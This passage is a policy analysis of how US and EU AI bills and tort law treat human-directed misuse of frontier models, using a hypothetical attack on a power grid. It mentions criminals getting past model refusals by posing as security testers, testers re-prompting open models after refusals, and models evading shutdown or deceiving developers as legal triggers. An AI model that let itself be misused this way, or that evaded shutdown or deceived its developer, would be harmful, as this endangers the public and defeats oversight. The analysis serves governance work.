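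The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that courts often follow but don't have to, sets out the exception in more detail. Under section 302B, a person can be negligent by creating an unreasonable risk that someone else will deliberately cause harm, even through a crime. Under section 448, the crime is a superseding cause unless the careless person realised, or should have realised, that he was creating an opportunity for crime. Under section 449, if conduct is negligent precisely because a crime is likely to follow, the crime does not excuse the negligence.

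Section 449 matters most for AI. If a developer releases a model that can hack into utilities and does nothing to keep criminals from using it, the release is careless mainly because a criminal might use the model. The developer therefore can't avoid liability just because a criminal did.

California makes the defendant prove that the crime was unforeseeable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), an official jury instruction, requires the defendant to show that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation by committing this type of act. A frontier developer would struggle to show that. OpenAI, for example, published Astra's Critical rating, so it could hardly claim that it did not foresee a hacker's interest in the model.

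Judges have still kept the exception fairly narrow. In *Hurn v. Greenway*, Fabe (2013), writing for Alaska's Supreme Court, refused to hold a woman liable for a killing by her friend's husband. The two women had danced suggestively to tease him, and he then fetched a gun and killed his wife. Fabe listed the Restatement's four examples of conduct that can make one person answerable for another's crime: defeating a victim's protections, bringing the victim and the criminal together in dangerous circumstances, giving the criminal the instrument for the crime, and acting with knowledge of unusual conditions that make a crime very likely.

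Someone can use a model to cause harm, but supplying the model is different from handing a pistol to a man who has just threatened his wife, because the developer provides the same model to millions of people, nearly all of them harmless.

A Washington State case illustrates the difference between creating a danger and failing to remove one. Seattle police stopped a disturbed young man, saw shotgun shells on the ground and left them there. He came back, apparently picked them up, and shot a passing driver. In *Robb v. City of Seattle*, Chief Justice Madsen (2013) held that the officers had no duty to remove the shells, because they had not supplied them or made the danger worse. Madsen contrasted the officers with a bus driver who got off and left an erratic passenger on board with the engine running. Releasing a model that can break into a utility looks more like leaving the bus running,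 since the company has put a new means of harm within someone's reach.

A victim must still prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably escape liability if someone got around the model's safeguards and ran a huge scam. He thought this was probably true even if the developer's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

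Another flaw in the argument from responsibility is that more than one party can be to blame for the same harm. A court can convict an attacker and still find that a company's carelessness made his crime easy. Even Anthropic accepted this in principle in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, which Weil quotes. The company wrote that a developer whose poor safety practices materially contributed to a catastrophe should "share liability", even if a downstream actor had partly caused it.

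### New York's clause on intervening actors

In AGORA's copy of New York's June 2025 RAISE Act, harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicts counts as the result of a developer's activities only under three conditions. The activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them. It must also have been reasonably possible to prevent or reduce the problem through better design, security measures or safety protocols. Legislators amended the act in 2026, so this clause may have been changed or removed.

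In the grid attack, the model would be a substantial factor if it wrote code that the attacker could not have written himself, but probably not if it only corrected the spelling in his emails.

The requirement of a "probable consequence" is harder to apply, because the answer depends on whether a court considers one user or all of them. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in ten million attacks a power grid each year. Any particular user is extremely unlikely to do so, but the developer should expect about ten attacks a year. A court should consider all the users, since the developer released the model to all of them. Even then, the clause may exclude the worst cases. If a model creates a 2% yearly chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic, the epidemic is foreseeable and most people would consider the risk intolerable, but few would call the epidemic probable.

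The condition about prevention makes sense when a court is deciding who should pay, because penalising a company for harm it could not have prevented would be harsh. It works badly for deciding whether to release a model. If a model were so dangerous that no safeguard could keep criminals from using it, the developer could argue that the resulting harm was not attributable to its activities. A court could avoid that result by treating withholding the model as an available safety protocol, but the text leaves unclear whether it counts as one.

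The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the clause as a legal defence. Its summary is slightly looser than the statute because it includes activities that were a substantial factor in "enabling or increasing the likelihood" of the harm. Almost any capable model might make an attack more likely, but far fewer would be a substantial factor in bringing one about. The clause seems more favourable to developers than California's jury instruction because its default is that the harm is not the developer's. This suggests that the state would have to prove the three conditions.

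Only the attorney general could have enforced the June 2025 text, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Victims could not have sued under it, but they would have kept any claims they had under other laws.

### The opposite default for guns

In 2005, Congress removed this kind of liability almost entirely for gun makers and sellers. The law, codified in the United States Code as *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars most lawsuits and administrative proceedings against them over the criminal misuse of their products. It allows some claims about defective guns, but if someone fired the gun in a criminal act, the law treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, however foreseeable the shooting was.

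Under the law's exceptions, victims can sue a seller that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to use it dangerously. They can also sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. An AI law modeled on this one would protect the developer in the grid attack even if its staff had predicted the attack, but it might not protect a developer that kept serving the attacker after identifying him as a hacker through its monitoring.

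The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act is the best American precedent for leaving other people's crimes out of a developer's responsibilities, but it doesn't justify leaving misuse out of a law like SB 53. Congress blocked lawsuits against the gun industry over other people's crimes, but kept the rules on who may make, sell and buy guns. One reason it gave was that federal, state and local laws already regulated the industry heavily. Frontier developers have no comparable set of rules, and the definition of catastrophic risk helps determine what their few rules cover.

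Congress also cited the constitutional right to bear arms, which has no obvious equivalent for access to a frontier model.

### Attackers whom punishment can't reach

Criminal law deters attackers only if they expect to be punished. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by punishment, which threatens attackers with consequences afterwards, and deterrence by denial, which makes an attack harder to carry out. Punishment works poorly against the people who worry legislators most. The threat of prison won't deter a terrorist who expects to die, and no American court is likely to try the operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign if, as Anthropic believes, the Chinese state sponsored them.

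Attackers also can't pay for the damage they cause. If the man who destroyed $1.2 billion of transformers had $100,000 in savings, the utility could recover less than 0.01% of its loss from him.

Lawmakers can then ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Legal economists call this party the least-cost avoider. Suppose a model creates a 2% yearly chance of the $1.2 billion attack, an expected loss of $24 million a year. The developer could halve that chance by spending $3 million on monitoring accounts, while utilities would have to spend $300 million on new equipment to do the same. The developer should act first, even though the attacker is more to blame and the utilities know more about their own networks.

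These figures are invented, and in some cases the utility could prevent the attack at lower cost than the developer. If the attack depended on a password that the utility had never changed, changing it would take five minutes and prevent the attack. New equipment would also stop hackers who don't use AI, which a model developer can't do through monitoring. So the cheapest-prevention argument supports giving the developer some duties when it can cut the risk at modest cost, but not every duty. A developer can't know whether it can do that without studying how people might misuse its model.

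The threat of lawsuits has similar limits for developers. Weil points out that once damages exceed what a company can pay, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse. A large developer might survive a $1.2 billion judgment, but no company could compensate the victims of an epidemic that killed a million people, which is a reason to require precautions in advance.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and they include large cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks the law should address. Lawmakers might prefer to regulate the people who use models, since they are closer to the harm, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such rules can be at least as burdensome as rules for models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply.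 They note that many harmful uses are already illegal, but they don't treat this as a reason to exempt developers.

### Can a model tell what a request is for?

Weil thinks there is an important difference between AI and guns, because nobody can make a gun that is useful for defending a home but not for murder, whereas developers are working on safeguards that would let a model do good work and refuse bad work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, doubt that a model can make that distinction reliably, because it usually lacks information about how people will use its answers.

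Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked page, which isn't shown to the model. A model that refused to write every such email would also refuse a lot of normal office work. They make the same point about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. On this view, a law that makes developers responsible for misuse requires them to prevent something their models cannot detect.

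The GTG-1002 campaign supports them, because Claude could not contact the victims to check whether they had hired the people posing as security testers.

Models have changed since 2024, though. An agent inside a utility's network can often identify the network's owner and predict what its next command would do to the equipment. That is far more context than a request for an email provides. The agent still can't confirm that the utility has agreed to the work, but its developer can ask for proof before giving a customer access to the most dangerous capabilities.

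Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners, but they also favour requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A company that reviews an account after hundreds of requests has much more information than a model that processes one request at a time. They also want testers to work out what attackers could do with new models, so that defenders get early warning. A law that covers misuse could require all of these measures.

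*AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. That seems right, and it is compatible with SB 53, which requires developers to apply safeguards against catastrophic risk but does not require the model itself to recognise every criminal.

### What safeguards achieve and cost

Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, can make the model refuse requests, restrict who uses it and monitor accounts.

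Refusals are the easiest of these to get around, as the GTG-1002 operators showed. Bernardi and colleagues list other ways safeguards fail. Users find prompts that defeat them, thieves may steal a model's weights, and some developers release models without safeguards because safeguards make the product worse.

Access tiers avoid part of the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because the company checks the customer's identity and work before it considers any request. Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5 this way, and OpenAI does the same for the less restricted version of Astra. A spy could still get a job at an approved company or steal one of its accounts, but that is harder than signing up with a false name.

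Monitoring can catch misuse that a model fails to refuse, as it did in the espionage campaign, though a few intrusions had already succeeded by then. Banning an account after a few days may be soon enough to limit the theft of documents, but it would be too late for an attack that shuts down a power grid in ten minutes.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much misuse developers' monitoring misses, because developers mostly publish the cases they catch. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about this lack of evidence in 2024. A duty to assess misuse could provide some of that evidence if it required developers to test their monitoring with staged attacks and publish the share that got through.

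The burden of restricting models to prevent misuse falls largely on people doing legitimate work. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse tradeoff. In their example, removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists, but also students and scientists who fight disease. Security researchers have the same difficulty because they need to find and exploit flaws to fix them. Access tiers help researchers at well-known institutions more than they help a two-person firm that tests a rural hospital's network.

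Even a very accurate filter can block a lot of honest work. Suppose one in a million biology requests is dangerous, and a filter stops 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it would stop 99 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 harmless for each dangerous one. This is a good argument for letting known researchers through and for treating a blocked request as a reason to look at the whole account. It is also a reason for lawmakers not to judge a developer by how often its model refuses.

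These burdens depend on which safeguards the law requires. A developer doesn't have to block any customers to study how a skilled team might use its model to attack a power grid.

### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, remove its training to refuse and run it on a computer the developer can't monitor. Holding the developer responsible for what strangers do with the model seems unfair, and it might lead developers to stop releasing open models.

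Critics of SB 1047 objected in August 2024 that the bill could hold developers responsible for harm from other people's use of open models, SC Media reported. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 15 August, eight members of Congress warned that the bill could discourage open releases, which startups and academics rely on. They also called its requirements premature because there were no standard safety frameworks for AI models. By then legislators had softened the bill, replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take "reasonable care". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the changes "window dressing".

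The objection was strong against SB 1047, which, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, would have let the attorney general seek damages for critical harm caused by a developer's failure to take reasonable care. A company thinking about an open release would have had to consider lawsuits over versions of its model that it had never seen. The objection is much weaker against a duty to check, because a developer can test an open model before release even though it can't supervise it afterward. The developer of an open model has more reason to test than the developer of a closed one, because it can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

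#### How far behind are open models?

A separate objection is that duties on closed models achieve little if criminals can soon download an open model that is just as good. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

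AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested particular hacking skills. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models did worse on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not match Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The headline range therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

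Safeguards barely slowed the testers: when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. The open models were also much cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though each V4-Pro attempt would be less likely to get far.

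AISI did not predict that open models would keep up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen, and neither open model matched them. If the same four-to-seven-month gap applied to those jumps, an open model would have caught up between August and November 2026. The findings cover only hacking, so they can't be used to estimate the gap in biology. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months.

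#### What a duty on closed models buys

Safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. For a few months, criminals who want the best model must get past a company that is watching for them, while defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Five months is long enough to update a web browser but much too short to replace the control equipment in a country's substations, so the value of the delay depends on what defenders have to fix and whether they start at once.

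Unlike safeguards, a duty to assess closed models helps forecast what downloadable models will soon be able to do. If a developer finds in April that its closed model can help a skilled team black out a region, utilities and governments know roughly what anyone may be able to download by the autumn. They need to know this even if every safeguard on the closed model works perfectly. SB 53 probably doesn't require the developer to check whether its model has this capability.

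The duty would also miss some of the models that matter. Both open models that AISI tested come from Chinese companies, which a US state would have trouble supervising. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that computing thresholds like those in the US laws can miss smaller models that are highly capable. The cost of reaching any given level of capability also falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They conclude that society will also have to adapt through better defences, backup systems and plans for rapid repair. These are good reasons not to rely on a misuse duty alone, but a delay of a few months is still worth having if the burden is small.

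### Counting only what the model adds

Criminals could find dangerous information in libraries and on the internet long before they had language models. Some people therefore argue that a law should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond those sources. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend comparing a new model with existing models and with technologies other than AI. They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. Astra and Mythos Preview have since made the finding about software flaws out of date, but the method is still sound.

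The argument justifies measuring misuse carefully, but it would justify leaving misuse out altogether only if models always added very little. Existing definitions are already written to isolate what the model adds. California's weapons item requires the help to be "expert-level", and the federal FRONTIER Act requires it to be "not publicly available". The idea resembles Madsen's distinction in the Seattle case, where the officers owed no duty because they had left the danger unchanged.

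The term "expert-level" excludes fewer and fewer models. According to AISI, models now outperform people with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If that counts as expert-level help, nearly every frontier model provides it, including models that may add little to what a beginner can do, as the trial with 153 beginners suggested.

The test of public availability can miss help that matters. A student trying to grow a dangerous virus might ask a model 300 questions over two months. Every answer is in some textbook, but a textbook can't work out from his description of a failed experiment which step went wrong. Much of what the model adds is this kind of tutoring. SB 53 may cover such help, because 300 passages scattered across a library are not in "a substantially similar form", but a developer could reply that each answer is individually public. Lawmakers could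 settle this by asking whether the model's help as a whole makes the harm materially easier to cause than other sources would, a test close to the one in the early version of SB 1047.

They would still have to decide whether "other sources" includes other models. If it does, each developer can argue that its model adds almost nothing to what the previous release offered. But if each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the previous one, the chance is 63% higher after ten releases. SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting information from other foundation models as public.

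That rule has a drawback too, because a company might have to spend heavily to keep criminals from getting help that they can download from a rival for free. It would be better to ignore other models when deciding whether a developer must assess a risk, and to consider them when deciding how expensive its safeguards need to be. The public would then learn how dangerous models had become in total, and developers would not have to guard information that everyone already had.

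### Checking without paying

Banks have to check whether their customers are laundering money, even though it is the customers who choose to commit the crime. Lawmakers can similarly require developers to study misuse and take reasonable precautions, while leaving the question of who pays after an attack to other laws. Someone who thinks it unfair to make a developer pay for a stranger's crime could still support that duty.

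The June 2025 RAISE text comes close to this arrangement. AGORA's copy requires large developers to describe their protections against misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", and to test whether misuse of a model could increase the risk of critical harm. But the legislators put their clause on intervening actors in the definition of critical harm, on which those duties depend. A developer could argue that it need not test for a terrorist attack, because the attack would not be a "probable consequence" of releasing the model and so would not be critical harm from the developer's activities. A court should reject this argument, because accepting it would leave very little of the duty to test for misuse. Drafters could prevent the argument by moving the clause to the law's penalty provisions.

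Separating the two duties completely is harder, because what a developer learns from checking can be used against it in court. A report warning that criminals could use a model to attack power grids is strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a developer may prefer not to look for dangerous capabilities, because if it finds one it can't remove, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks. They would have outsiders do the testing, since outsiders may have better incentives. Legislators could also stop victims from using a mandatory assessment as evidence, but victims would then lose some of the best proof that a company had been reckless.

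Failing to check for misuse is already a poor defence, because section 448 of the Restatement also covers what a person should have realised. The defence would be even weaker under a law that required those checks, since a developer that skipped them would have broken that law before anyone attacked the grid.

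## Should reporting, halting a model and liability share one definition?

Reporting, halting a model and liability should probably not share one definition, because a mistake does much more harm in some cases than in others. An unnecessary report wastes a little of an official's time, while halting a model for a poor reason may deprive millions of people of a service they use lawfully. In liability law, a broad definition can hurt victims, because some bills use the definition to identify harms a company does not have to pay for.

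Suppose a criminal persuades a frontier model to write malicious code and uses it to attack a power company. He has an ordinary customer account, he approves every important step, and the model does what he asks. The attack destroys $200 million worth of transformers and hurts nobody. This is serious human-directed misuse, but the damage is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act.

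### What a developer must report

SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report this attack, because it fits none of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The criminal never obtained the model's weights, the model was following its user's instructions, and it did not deceive its developer, though a person deceived it. The damage is also too small to count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

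Even if the blackout killed 40 people, the developer could still argue that it had nothing to report. California's conditions about death and injury apply only to the categories for model weights and loss of control, and 40 deaths fall short of the threshold for a catastrophe. Legislators probably did not intend this.

The FRONTIER Act has the same four categories, but the U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't require death or injury for incidents involving weights or loss of control. The omission looks deliberate, because *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, also lists loss of control without requiring harm. The bill would also require developers to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days.

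The FRONTIER Act would require a report on a harmless loss of control but not on the attack on the power company, which destroyed $200 million of equipment. This is because misuse by an ordinary customer counts only once it reaches the catastrophic threshold. If the damage were $1.2 billion, the bill's wording on cyber weapons would probably make the attack reportable.

Treating the two differently makes some sense. The power company and the police will know about the attack anyway, while a brief loss of control may be visible only to the developer and may be an early sign of worse to come. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP in December that as models become more powerful, it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Reports of harmless failures are one way to find out why before a failure causes harm.

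But the police may not know that the criminal used a model, and they almost certainly won't know how he got past its safeguards. The developer can look that up in its records. Other developers need the information quickly, since the same trick may work on their models.

Trahan's revised summary of 19 November includes near misses, but no bill text yet defines the term. If it covers only models that nearly escape, the gap for misuse will remain. If it also covers people who nearly cause harm with a model, a developer that closed a hacker's account an hour before he could cut the power would have to report the incident to the government.

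#### Wider reporting rules

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would probably have covered the $200 million attack. It counted unauthorized use of a model as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a criminal attack that wrecked part of a power grid would be fairly good evidence. It is unclear whether this wording survived the 2026 amendments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted incident reporting. If New York and Illinois now use California's four categories, none of the three states would require a report of the attack.

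The EU's AI Act also comes closer to covering the attack. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, even if the AI system leads to the harm only indirectly, and destroying $200 million of equipment is serious by any ordinary standard. The definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but that part may not apply because the power company can replace its transformers.

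The EU definition is hard to apply to smaller losses because it sets no minimum amount. A developer can't easily tell whether the theft of $300,000 from a small firm is serious harm to property, and may never learn how much the victim lost. A cautious developer might report thousands of minor frauds, and officials could then miss a more serious report about the power grid.

A US law could avoid both problems by giving misuse its own reporting threshold. For example, it could require a report when a developer has good reason to believe someone got past its safeguards and used the model in an attack on critical infrastructure, or in one that did more than $10 million of damage. The developer would not have to report every refused request. Each report would take little work, since the FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, plus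 anything the new Under Secretary for AI Security adds by regulation. Reports would also be confidential.

### Who can halt a model, and when

An order to halt a model could cost its developer most of its revenue and cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Officials should therefore need a stronger reason to halt a model than to ask for a report about it. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill (the AEGIS Act) and the AI Kill Switch Act differ in their triggers and in who decides first.

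Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The $200 million attack falls below the damage threshold, but the Secretary would be judging the risk of another attack. If criminals were already sharing the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, and the model could help them do more than $1 billion of damage, the Secretary could probably justify an order. An order would be hard to defend if only one man knew the prompts and the developer had closed his account.

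The Secretary's order could restrict particular customers, uses or means of access, or let the model run only with specified safeguards, instead of shutting it down entirely. Such limits are usually a better response to misuse. For example, the developer might have to check the identity of anyone who wants help with hacking tools, while office workers keep using the model to draft letters. A full shutdown makes more sense when a model acts without any customer, because closing accounts won't stop it.

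Neither kind of order would do much about a model whose weights are public. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so they would not reach a stranger who had already downloaded a copy.

#### The Kill Switch Act looks at past harm

The AI Kill Switch Act relies more on what a model has already done. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one trigger as conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages. The attack on the power company caused twice that dollar amount in equipment damage alone. Since the bill refers to economic damages, other companies' business losses during the blackout may count too.

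Whether the attack is a trigger may depend on the word "unintended". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the damage trigger as "unintended conduct", while Politico's account doesn't mention intention. If the word means unintended by the developer, the law covers the attack, because only the criminal intended the damage. If it means unintended by the user, the law probably doesn't cover the attack, and the $100 million threshold would then apply mainly to accidents and autonomous conduct.

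Past damage is easier to prove than future risk, but it is a poor guide to whether a shutdown would help. By the time officials establish that an attack cost $200 million, the developer may have closed the account and fixed the weakness. The triggers that could apply before any harm occurs, such as evading shutdown, concern a model's own behaviour. Under these triggers, officials could act early against a model that resists control, but not against an obedient model that criminals are about to use to attack a city's water supply.

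A shutdown can also cause harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving operations that depend on the technology to a backup system or an earlier version. If the power company used the same model to balance supply and demand, switching it off during the attack might make the blackout worse.

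The bill's reporting duty is as unclear about intention as its damage trigger. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast, and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass the bill before the session ends.

#### Could an administration abuse the power?

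A government with the power to halt models could use it against a company it dislikes. Politico reported in July that the White House had recently clamped down on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, and that other governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over the models they use. Politico did not suggest that the restrictions were improper, but its report shows that officials are willing to step in.

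According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let only the Department of Commerce seek to block a model, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would instead issue the order directly, and the developer would have to challenge it afterwards.

A suspension under the FRONTIER Act could end before a court reviews it. The Act lets the Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If a hostile Secretary let the provisional order run out without issuing a final one, the company would lose six weeks of business and could challenge the suspension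 in court only on constitutional grounds.

The bill does limit this tactic. The Secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The breadth of the definition matters more when court review comes late. Nearly every frontier model can write malicious code, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "cyber weapon", so an official looking for a pretext to halt a model could easily find one. If a judge has to approve the order first, Congress can more safely include a long list of routes, because a weak claim should fail before the model stops. Yet Anthropic's draft, which requires a judge's approval first, has the shorter list, while the FRONTIER Act, which delays review, has the longer one.

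Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's coverage of directed cyberattacks and require a judge to review a provisional order within, say, three days, so officials could still act at once in an emergency. Going to a judge first need not cause a long delay either, because courts can issue emergency orders within hours. That is too slow to stop a ten-minute attack on a power grid, but the Secretary of Commerce would probably be too slow as well.

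Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has nearly the opposite complaint about the FRONTIER Act. It objects that developers would decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model, and that the government could step in only later. This is a good reason to strengthen the checks before release, but a weaker one for making emergency orders easier to issue, because an official who needs such an order is already acting late.

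### Broad definitions can protect companies

As far as their published terms show, none of the three federal proposals would stop the power company from suing the developer for negligence to recover the cost of its transformers. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law expressly exempt generally applicable laws. The $1 billion threshold would be irrelevant because a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, not whether the attack was a catastrophe.

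The definition matters when legislators use it to protect someone from lawsuits. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois Senate bill that used the term "critical harms" to define which harms developers would be protected from liability for. A company would normally prefer a short list of harms and a high threshold in a reporting law, but a long list and a low threshold if the list determines what victims can't sue over.

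If a liability shield began at $1 billion in losses and covered attacks directed by people, the power company that lost $200 million could sue, but a company that lost $1.2 billion could not, unless an exception applied. If the shield and the reporting rule shared one definition, legislators who lowered the threshold to $100 million to get more reports would also take away the power company's claim.

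The FRONTIER Act contains a protection of this kind, but for verifiers rather than developers. It would make a licensed verification organisation immune from claims over losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. Without this immunity, few firms would check OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards for a fee, because a single attack could cost them $1 billion.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity could therefore leave the victim of a larger financial loss with fewer rights than the victim of a smaller one, which would be odd. Suppose a verifier certifies safeguards it knows to be useless, and a criminal then does $1.2 billion of damage with a cyber weapon that the model wrote. If nobody is hurt, the power company can't sue the verifier. If the damage is only $200 million, the immunity probably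 doesn't apply, because no catastrophic risk has come about. The company could then sue, though it might lose, since it would have to show that the verifier owed it a duty of care.

Adding more kinds of misuse to the bill's definition of catastrophic risk would extend both this immunity and the duty to assess models. Congress could prevent that by writing the immunity separately and removing it for any wilful misconduct. States could do the same with any immunity they give developers. Legislators who want to protect careful companies can specify the care required, without reusing a reporting law's list of dangers.

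### Which state laws would a federal law displace?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Baker Botts describes similar preemption in Anthropic's draft. For transparency and audits, how far the FRONTIER Act's ban reaches depends on how the Act defines catastrophic risk. If Congress added election manipulation to the definition, developers would have to assess it under federal law, but states could no longer make their own rules on what developers disclose about it.

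Incident reporting is more troubling, because the ban on state rules is wider than the federal duty that would replace them. The U.S. House of Representatives text would ban state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Its examples include the material failure of a safety mitigation, whether or not the failure creates a catastrophic risk. The federal duty covers only the four kinds of critical safety incident.

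If California amended SB 53 to make developers report the $200 million attack, the FRONTIER Act would probably displace the amendment, even though the federal bill does not require a report either. No US government would then be entitled to a report under these laws. The bill's ban on state reporting duties also covers developers of any AI model, while its own duties apply only to frontier developers, so a state might be unable to require reports about smaller models. Drafters could fix this by displacing state reporting duties only for incidents that developers must report under the federal law.

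A Utah bill shows how much depends on which subjects Congress chooses. HB 286, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for some chatbots, publish plans to protect children. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

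If Utah passed the same bill after the FRONTIER Act became law, the federal act would displace the bill's requirements for general safety plans and incident reports. The child protection plans would probably survive, because the act allows state rules that protect minors from harm. The whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, since it does not fall under any of the three subjects.

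ARI objects that this preemption has no end date. The June draft would have frozen state laws for only three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against even that. A permanent ban is particularly risky with a closed federal list, because states might be unable to require even an incident report about a new danger until Congress added it.

The plan in Trahan's November summary would avoid this by making the federal rules a floor that states could exceed. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a floor, Broadband Breakfast reports. It says he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. With a floor, adding directed cyberattacks to the federal definition would raise the minimum in every state without weakening stricter state laws.

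A federal floor still needs a rule for comparing state laws with it. Suppose a state requires developers to report every directed attack that does more than $100 million of damage, but gives them 15 days. The federal law covers fewer attacks but allows only 72 hours, so each law is stricter in one respect. It is sensible to compare them provision by provision, so that a developer must report a $200 million attack that only the state law covers, and must meet the federal deadline for any attack the federal law covers. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might strike down the state law and leave the $200 million attack unreported.

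The table assumes that legislators broaden the definition to include more human-directed misuse, and compares who would benefit.

| Legal consequence | Effect of a broader definition | Who mainly benefits | The $200 million attack under current texts and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Developers report more misuse | Officials, other developers and possible future victims | Probably not reportable under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act; probably reportable in the EU |
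| Power to halt a model | Officials have more grounds to act | The public, if officials use the power well; rivals of the halted company, if they don't | FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft: only if it points to a much larger imminent risk; Kill Switch Act: may depend on "unintended" |
| Liability for harm | More victims can claim under the statute | Victims | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| Protection from liability | Fewer victims can sue | Developers or verifiers | A shield that began at $1 billion would not block the claim |
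| Preemption as a ceiling | Federal law displaces more state duties | Developers that want one set of rules | A state duty to report it would probably fall, with no federal duty in its place |
| Preemption as a floor | The minimum rises in every state | People in states with weak laws or none | A stricter state duty to report it could stand |
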